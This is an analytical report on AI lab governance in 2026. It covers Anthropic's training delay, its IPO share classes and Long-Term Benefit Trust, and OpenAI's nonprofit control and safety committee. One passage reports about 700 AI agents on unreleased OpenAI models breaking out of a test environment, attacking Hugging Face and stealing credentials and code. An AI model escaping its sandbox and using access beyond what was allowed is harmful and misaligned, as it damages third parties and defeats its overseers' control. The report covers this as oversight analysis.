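Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety work and was transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan. They come mainly from the teams that train the models and run them for customers. This step may slow model development the most, because chips not needed for pretraining can be put to other work the same day, while an engineer who moves to security stops improving the next model for as long as the new job lasts.

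### How much difference six weeks makes

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Eli Lifland works. The model estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

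The estimate is so small partly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its scientists can keep improving their methods and existing models until January, and the delayed training run can then use what they have learned, which makes up for much of the lost time. Other labs can also carry on as before.

The same group estimates that the waiting period matters more. A 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The effect is larger because the wait applies again to every new model, so the delays add up. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

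Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay can lose a company much of its lead over a competitor but hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous system. Amodei wanted the time to make the weights harder to steal and the model better aligned, and did not present postponement as the main purpose. Whether six weeks are enough depends on what the transferred staff achieve, which Lifland's figure does not measure.

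Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. On that view, Anthropic's steps are useful mostly as practice and as an example to others.

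### What explains the decisions

The next table compares five possible explanations. "For" means public evidence supports the explanation, and "against" means the decision went against that pressure.

| Decision | Rivalry | Investors | Scarce compute | Reputation | Safety judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's short tests, 2024–25 | For | Possible | No sign | Against | Disputed |
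| OpenAI's competition clause, 2025 | For | Possible | No sign | Against | Partly for |
| Anthropic's dropped promise, 2026 | For | Possible | No sign | Against | Partly for |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 2026 | Against | Against | No sign | Possible | For |
| Anthropic's delays, 2026 | Against | Unclear | Possible | For | For |

Rivalry is the best-supported explanation for the decisions that relaxed something, because the companies or their staff cited it. Investors may still have been part of the reason. OpenAI would have had less cause to fear a Google announcement if it had not needed to persuade investors repeatedly that it was ahead. Investors do not have to ask for a quick launch to have this effect, so there may be no record of their influence. But a nonprofit laboratory with secure funding might also race for prestige, as scientists have often done, so not all rivalry should be counted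 as investor pressure.

A compute shortage is a plausible explanation for Anthropic's delay, because the company bought expensive short-term capacity in 2026 and starting a large training run later leaves more chips for paying customers. But if a shortage were the real reason, Anthropic would be unlikely to move engineers away from inference (running models for customers), since those engineers help it serve more people with the same chips. A shortage may still have made the delay easier to accept.

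Reputation is harder to separate from safety in Anthropic's case, because Amodei treats reputation as part of the plan. He wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible, so that employees and customers reward them and other labs copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. A delay that improves the company's image therefore serves that plan. It is unclear whether Anthropic would also accept a delay that nobody noticed, because the protests and the coalition's statement had given it a strong reason to do something visible that month.

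Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that sometimes it does not, and sometimes it has little choice. Anthropic's record in 2026 is similarly mixed. In February it withdrew its promise to pause, and in June it released Fable 5 with a crude biology filter rather than wait weeks or months for a better one. In November it delayed a training run and some launches that it had not publicly promised to delay.

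Investors had unusually little influence over Anthropic in late November. The company had just sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), so it did not need new money soon, and the founders controlled just over half of the general vote. Amodei wrote only that the company had decided on the delay "recently", so it is unclear whether it did so before or after the public bought shares on 19 November, although Anthropic had mentioned slowing down in its S-1. If it had already decided and kept quiet until the sale was over, that would suggest it feared investors' reaction, even though it went ahead with the delay.

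OpenAI had less freedom in September, when it was still looking for money. That made its decision harder, but it gave up less, because a newer Astra model was ready within two months.

### What the delays cost, and how Anthropic's shares responded

Neither company seems to have published a figure for lost revenue. Johnson quotes Amodei's phrase "costly delays", but it has no amount attached.

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $60 billion a year in the third quarter. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would lose the company roughly $60 billion × 10% × 6 ÷ 52, or about $0.7 billion. If the model would raise revenue by 30%, the loss would be about $2.1 billion. The actual loss could be much higher if business customers moved to a competitor in the meantime and stayed there, or close to zero if Anthropic made up the lost time later in development.

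The pause in releases probably costs more in the short run, since it affects finished models that Anthropic could otherwise sell now. On the same 10% assumption, each month of waiting costs about $0.5 billion. Sales to verified customers might offset part of that loss if they get the new models early.

Idle chips would have cost money too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's research computing and infrastructure cost about $370 million a week. Leaving a tenth of that capacity idle for six weeks would have wasted about $220 million, but the company had plenty of other uses for the chips.

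The best available number for OpenAI is the autumn gap between its revenue and its plan, roughly $1 billion a month. The absence of GPT-6.1 Astra may explain some of this gap, but it can hardly explain most of it, because the gap remained after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17% above the offering price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The next morning they fell 6% before the market opened, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and in the following week they dropped below $83.

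Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day of the essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it on Axios shortly before trading began in New York, and the shares opened about 7% higher. They closed at $106.45, up 15.86%, which added about $190 billion to the company's market value, according to the South Korean news site inews24 (정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). That increase in market value is about 90 times the larger estimate of lost revenue above.

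The delay was probably not the only reason for the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index gained 1.45% that day and that Anthropic's shares had already risen on the previous Friday. 정 thinks that investors liked the emphasis on safety, but also mentions bargain hunters buying after the shares fell below the offering price. On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Rumours of a breakthrough had circulated all weekend, so they may have affected even the opening price. Investors could easily have bought the shares because the company's unreleased models looked so powerful.

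The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. The shares went on rising and reached a record of $123.18 during trading on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered to profits, or that a careful company would win more business from banks and hospitals. Some may have welcomed a company in less of a hurry to spend.

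The share price could not have caused a decision that Anthropic had already made, but it may affect the next one. If the safety work is unfinished in January, Amodei can extend the delay knowing that investors reacted well to the first one. But shareholders who paid up to $123 a share, and employees whose shares have risen in value, would have more to lose if a competitor released a better model while Anthropic waited.

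## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the demands of its investors

Anthropic was able to accept its November delays partly because it had just sold shares to the public. OpenAI has usually had to make such decisions while trying to raise money. It began as a charity and changed its legal structure twice to attract investors, who made part of their funding conditional on the second change. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can halt a release. But when the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, it had to reinstate him within five days.

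### From donations to capped returns

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners, so donors could expect no financial return. Backers had pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received a little over $130 million, far too little for the compute its researchers wanted.

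In 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take money from investors and promise staff a share of future profits. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose one of the first investors put in $10 million, which set its cap at $1 billion. It would keep all of a $400 million share of the profits, but if its share came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get $2 billion of that. The cap therefore cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became enormously profitable. The Economist reported that OpenAI planned to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the $1 billion cap would pass $6 billion after ten years.

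Microsoft became OpenAI's largest investor, with about $13 billion committed by 2023. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on who ran the company. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members supported the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work there, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority of the board had the legal power to replace the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

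The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no details. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason for his removal, and former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or finances, and that the directors had acted within their authority. These accounts overlap, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety either.

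By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, a new AI research group to lead. It also promised jobs to OpenAI's staff and soon said it would match their pay. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat.

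The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell about $1 billion of their shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. That would have averaged $1.3 million per employee, although longer-serving staff had much more to sell than recent hires. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. It is hard to tell how much the money influenced the staff, because almost everyone signed the letter, including people with few shares, and many were angry that the board would not explain itself.

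### Why legal control failed

The board had legal control of OpenAI but not of the staff and compute the company needed to operate. Staff could resign at any time. Microsoft supplied the compute and had rights to use OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that Microsoft had the people, compute and data to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have been left with a company that had few employees, while the same people built similar models for a corporation that no nonprofit controlled.

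By holding out, the board would then have served the mission only if the end of OpenAI was good for humanity. Toner reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That position is coherent, but very few employees were going to accept it from a board that had given them no evidence against Altman.

The directors also made mistakes that had little to do with the nonprofit structure. They had no permanent successor ready and named two interim chief executives in three days. If they had documented their case for the dismissal and had a credible replacement, they might have kept enough staff to stay on the board. Investors had no vote in these decisions. Reuters reported that some considered suing the board, but Microsoft's job offers probably mattered more because they made the staff's threat to leave believable.

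### Funding that depended on restructuring

Investors put their demands into contracts in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Reuters reported that the investment would turn into shares only if OpenAI changed its structure and removed the cap on returns. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not make these changes within two years. In December, OpenAI published its case for changing its structure, writing that at the scale of capital it now wanted, investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

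SoftBank's condition is easier to verify because SoftBank is a listed company and disclosed the condition to its shareholders. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. If OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, the total could fall to $20 billion, a reduction larger than OpenAI's revenue for the year.

OpenAI gave investors less than it had first planned. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Prompted by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the conversion that October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December.

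| Structure | Who controls OpenAI | What investors can earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's board | Nothing |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Up to a multiple of their investment |
| Public benefit corporation, 2025 | Directors whom the Foundation appoints | No limit |

This is much stronger evidence of investors' influence than anything known about drug royalties, advertising or model releases, because SoftBank itself disclosed a date and a sum. It does not prove that OpenAI changed its structure unwillingly. Altman argued that capped returns made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate, but not in a field with many strong competitors. OpenAI's managers may have welcomed a deadline that made the change look unavoidable. The deadline also gave the attorneys general leverage, because each month of negotiation brought OpenAI closer to losing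 the money.

### The terms with Delaware and California

State attorneys general supervise charities, whose assets must serve a charitable purpose. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let the conversion go ahead on conditions that appear in Delaware's statement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. These are the most important ones for investors:

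- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes with a special class of shares, called Class N.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
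- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or, with limited exceptions, to issue shares that vote on directors.

The rule on safety is stricter than the usual legal requirement that directors of a public benefit corporation balance competing interests. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics, points out that OpenAI has not said publicly what counts as a safety and security issue. The decision whether to release a model that failed a test surely counts. Directors could more easily treat a tight launch schedule, or a transfer of compute from safety research to a product, as an ordinary business decision.

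California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a loss of its power over directors. The state can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the Foundation's expense.

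An attorney general who received notice and objected, however, would still have to persuade a judge. The memorandum also lets the board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N shares. The conditions therefore protect the nonprofit better from investors than from its own directors.

### How the safety committee has used its power

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May of that year, Altman was one of the four directors leading it, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The following year, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

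Some evidence now counts against that view. In May 2026 Kolter testified in court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted. This sworn testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a model in practice. But the public record does not show which models it delayed, why, or for how long, so the delays may have cost OpenAI very little. Even so, the committee can use its power more easily than the 2023 board could use its own, because postponing one launch does not lead 700 people to threaten to resign, as the board's decision did.

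In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

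The committee oversees model development as well as release, so it could have demanded changes to the tests. It is unclear whether anyone had told it about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack.

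California opened its own investigation in September and soon issued a subpoena, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November it sued the company and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply to any company, so California did not need the memorandum to bring a case.

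Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bonta has yet to prove this accusation. The lawsuit could produce internal documents showing what OpenAI's managers considered when they let the tests continue. Outsiders have lacked this kind of evidence for most of the labs' decisions.

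### The Foundation as overseer and shareholder

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a director who wasn't on the company's board, and OpenAI met the deadline with about six weeks to spare. Christiano takes the possibility of a catastrophe from advanced AI seriously, and OpenAI could have met the requirement with someone much less likely to object to a release.

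Some of the other directors have a personal or business interest in OpenAI's growth. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that Altman and D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. A customer's interest is less worrying than a shareholding in one of OpenAI's chip suppliers, because a bank that uses ChatGPT might want OpenAI to be careful.

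The Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates a conflict even for directors with no such ties. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

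The Foundation received 26% of the company in the conversion, and Not For Private Gain estimates that later investment may have reduced this to about 22.3%. If a safety delay lowered a $1.25 trillion valuation by 1%, the Foundation, with the smaller stake, would lose about $2.8 billion on paper. That is nearly three times the $1 billion it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year.

The ban on considering shareholders' financial interests should cover this loss, because the Foundation is a shareholder. But a director might sincerely believe that the money would have helped cure a disease, and that the mission therefore favours the release. A court would find it difficult to tell that argument apart from an ordinary wish for a higher valuation.

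Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can overrule the company on safety.

### Health research grants

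The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. Its first science programme, launched in April 2026, funds research on Alzheimer's disease. In September it announced more than $125 million for universities and nonprofits that create or preserve scientific data, as Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) describe in *Public Data for Health*. They give three examples:

- OpenADMET will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and run competitions to predict it. Such predictions could help chemists reject unsuitable molecules before human trials.
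- CTD Commons will try to obtain the regulatory files of failed or abandoned drugs, including letters exchanged with the FDA, and make them public.
- The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of hundreds of tumours and how strongly patients' immune cells react to them. Researchers need this to design personal cancer vaccines.

These are sensible things for a charity to fund. A company gains little by publishing records of a failed drug, although those records could save another team years of work. Better public data would also make AI models more useful in drug research, so the grants may help OpenAI sell Rosalind. But the data will be open to all and may help Anthropic and Isomorphic as well, so self-interest is a weak explanation for the grants.

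The amount of spending is easier to criticise than the choice of projects. $1 billion in a year would be about 0.6% of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, while US law requires private foundations to spend about 5%. But almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, which are hard to sell in large amounts. An IPO would make it easier to sell shares and give away more, so the Foundation has a charitable reason to want one.

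### Musk's lawsuit and the delayed IPO

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The verdict removed one threat to the new structure and to a stock market listing. The trial also put Kolter, Taylor and the former directors under oath in public, which the regulators had not done.

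Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list until 2027 and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but found too little interest, and now seeks up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had reportedly raised $11 billion by early November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

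Earlier investors may also be pressing for a listing. Amazon paid $15 billion of its February investment at first and made the other $35 billion depend on unpublished conditions. The Information reported that an IPO was one way to meet them. If so, OpenAI again has to reach a corporate milestone to collect money it has already announced.

People who buy shares in the IPO will not be able to vote on directors unless the Foundation agrees to issue shares with that right. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who doubts that OpenAI's arrangement will last, told Gioino that if the arrangement makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. They could refuse, but the first commitment in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the document also mentions the jobs and tax revenue the company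 brings. An attorney general would have to consider these when blocking a change that investors wanted.

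## Anthropic's stock market listing and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public before OpenAI did and gave the buyers very little power. Its seven founders kept a majority of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept the right to elect most of the directors. To sell the shares, Anthropic had to publish its accounts, its main contracts and its rules on who controls the company. Outsiders can therefore examine investors' influence over Anthropic in much more detail than their influence over OpenAI.

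### How much the listing raised

The day before pricing its shares, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million of them at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It set the price at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. At $83 each, that is about 980 million shares, more than planned. The banks managing the sale also had an option to buy more shares, up to an extra 15% under the original plan, which would explain why Anthropic later announced a total of about $93.5 billion.

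According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, after fees, from its public offering and a private sale alongside it. Several suppliers bought shares at the same time. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money to buy some of that equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares. Google bought about $10 billion, but its purchase also reduced the further funding that Anthropic could request from Google to $10 billion, down from $20 billion. So some of the money raised was an early payment of funding that Google had already offered on conditions.

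By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. Phillips expected the company to have roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after the listing. That is less than the other figures suggest, and it may leave out longer-term investments.

### Three versions of the third-quarter result

Anthropic's revenue rose 47%, from $11,555 million in the second quarter of 2026 to $16,956 million in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, so Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, emphasised the slowdown. Much of the growth comes from customers who already used Claude a year earlier and now spend about nine times as much.

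Whether Anthropic made money in the quarter depends on the measure.

| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net result | Loss of about $23 billion | Everything, including changes in the value of financial instruments |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million | Revenue minus the costs of running the business |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $1.9 billion | The operating result without some costs that management sets aside |

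The adjusted profit is an estimate that applies the 11% margin Mowshowitz cites from Bloomberg to the quarter's revenue.

Almost $22 billion of the net loss was a non-cash charge. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules can require a company to treat such notes as a debt that grows as its shares become more valuable. If investors paid $10 billion for notes that would now convert into $15 billion of shares, the company records a loss of $5 billion, although it has paid out no money. Mowshowitz attributes the net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year to this accounting, and notes that Anthropic's cash flow in those months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The third-quarter charge probably has the same cause. The notes leave the other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company, but the charge cannot make Anthropic run out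 of money.

The operating loss is more informative. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It seems fair to exclude that charge when judging whether customers cover the company's costs, but not the short-notice compute, which Anthropic had to pay for and will have to rent again whenever demand exceeds its contracted supply.

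Anthropic's revenue therefore nearly covered its costs, including research, in a quarter when OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors have less power over a company that doesn't need their money soon, but Anthropic has promised to spend far more in later years.

### A compute bill of about $110 billion a year

Published totals for Anthropic's spending commitments range from about $750 billion to $900 billion, probably in large part because they date from different times. Anthropic's October filing described its contracts but left the total blank, so readers had to add them up. Mowshowitz got roughly $800 billion. On 2 November the company gave the total as $895.4 billion, which covers leases as well as purchases and includes contracts signed after the end of September. Its commitment to Google's cloud business alone had grown from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion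 in the week between the two filings. The later total is the better one, and the $900 billion in many news reports is that number rounded.

About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $110 billion a year over a little more than four years. That is roughly 1.6 times Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $68 billion, which is four times its third-quarter revenue. Annual payments will probably start below the average and rise above it as new data centres open.

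Anthropic can pay these bills if it keeps growing. The table shows the total revenue it would earn from 2027 to 2030, starting from $68 billion in 2026.

| Yearly growth | Total revenue, 2027–2030 |
| --- | --- |
| None | $272 billion |
| 20% | About $440 billion |
| 40% | About $675 billion |

If revenue grew 20% a year, the commitments would use up all of it and leave nothing for salaries. At 40%, they would take about two thirds, which a software company could sustain. Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 40% in the third quarter alone, so 40% a year is plausible. But growth can also stop suddenly, as OpenAI's did in the autumn. If Anthropic's did, its $200 billion would cover less than two years of the average annual bill.

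Anthropic can also borrow. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) describes an arrangement in which notes held by Broadcom would cover $42 billion of chip rent. Anthropic would add the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, so the interest would compound. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. Borrowing this way would postpone the pressure to earn more, but also increase it.

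### Google's revenue targets

The same contracts contain the most direct link between an investor and Anthropic's sales. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic can meet such targets only by selling more, and one way to do that is to release a better model sooner. SoftBank's condition for OpenAI, by contrast, concerned the company's legal structure, which managers and regulators could settle among themselves.

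There is no public evidence that Google has used this right to influence a release. Anthropic has also been less exposed to it since the listing, because it received $10 billion from Google through the share sale and has other cash. The right still deserves more attention than Google's shareholding, which carries almost no votes, because it is a written term that rewards revenue, and Google both supplies Anthropic's compute and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon, Anthropic's other large partner, has agreed to cap its stake at 12%.

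### Five classes of shares

Anthropic divides ownership and control among five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
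| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offering price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, and the seven together own about 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They would then own about 2% of the company but would still hold 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic cannot dilute the Class F share by issuing new stock.

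Anthropic tells buyers of its Class A shares that they will generally not be able to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". If a hedge fund bought every Class A share on the market and proposed that Anthropic release the models it is holding back, the founders could still vote the proposal down. Public shareholders could decide the matter only if most of the founders could not agree on how to use the Class F share. Its votes would then follow the split among Class A shares, so a proposal with 60% support among Class A holders would pass.

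The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then control the general vote, but the Trust would still elect most of the directors because Class T has no expiry date. Anthropic would also divide its board into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders who wanted new directors would have to wait for each group's term to end.

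Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes a seven-member board on which holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The new structure reserves no seat for investors. The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that Anthropic had to ask its existing shareholders to approve the founders' control. The new share classes appear in the final filings, so enough shareholders evidently agreed.

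In 2026 Anthropic's investors accepted a structure that weakened their own votes, which suggests that a lab has more bargaining power when it needs money less. Anthropic had more money than it was spending, and its investors probably expected the shares to do well even with weaker votes. OpenAI needed money badly in 2024 and 2025, so its investors could insist on a new structure.

### Who can overrule the Trust

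When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental structure but did not say how large the supermajority had to be. In October 2026 loops could not find the failsafe in the company's latest charter. The charter let Anthropic convert the Trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other share classes agreed. loops concluded that any way of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

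According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The employees' role explains why Anthropic created Class E, which has no other obvious use. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as a vote on "specified protections". Public shareholders cannot remove the Trust against the founders' wishes, and Amazon and Google have no general vote.

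The OpenAI Foundation has to notify California's attorney general before it consents to losing its power over OpenAI's directors. No state official has a similar role in the governance of Anthropic, which was never a charity. The trustees, who choose their own successors, would have to defend the Trust themselves.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Trust's share ends up with someone who does not support the company's mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. That protection is fairly weak on its own, because the law lets directors decide how much weight to give the public benefit.

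### Is the Trust strong enough to matter?

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety promises, argued that the Trust might be powerless, since nobody outside Anthropic knew how easily shareholders could override it. The worry now is more that the founders and staff could override it than that outside investors could.

Popular AI notes that Anthropic's S-1 explicitly denies the Trust's trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop the release of a model they thought too dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and the directors would then have to instruct the chief executive. According to loops, Anthropic must warn the Trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But the trustees might learn of a disagreement over an ordinary launch too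 late to act.

The Trust has also been slow to use its power to elect directors. Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and by early October the Trust had still not filled his seat. For about five months, it therefore lacked the board majority it was entitled to elect. The board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was entitled to break most ties.

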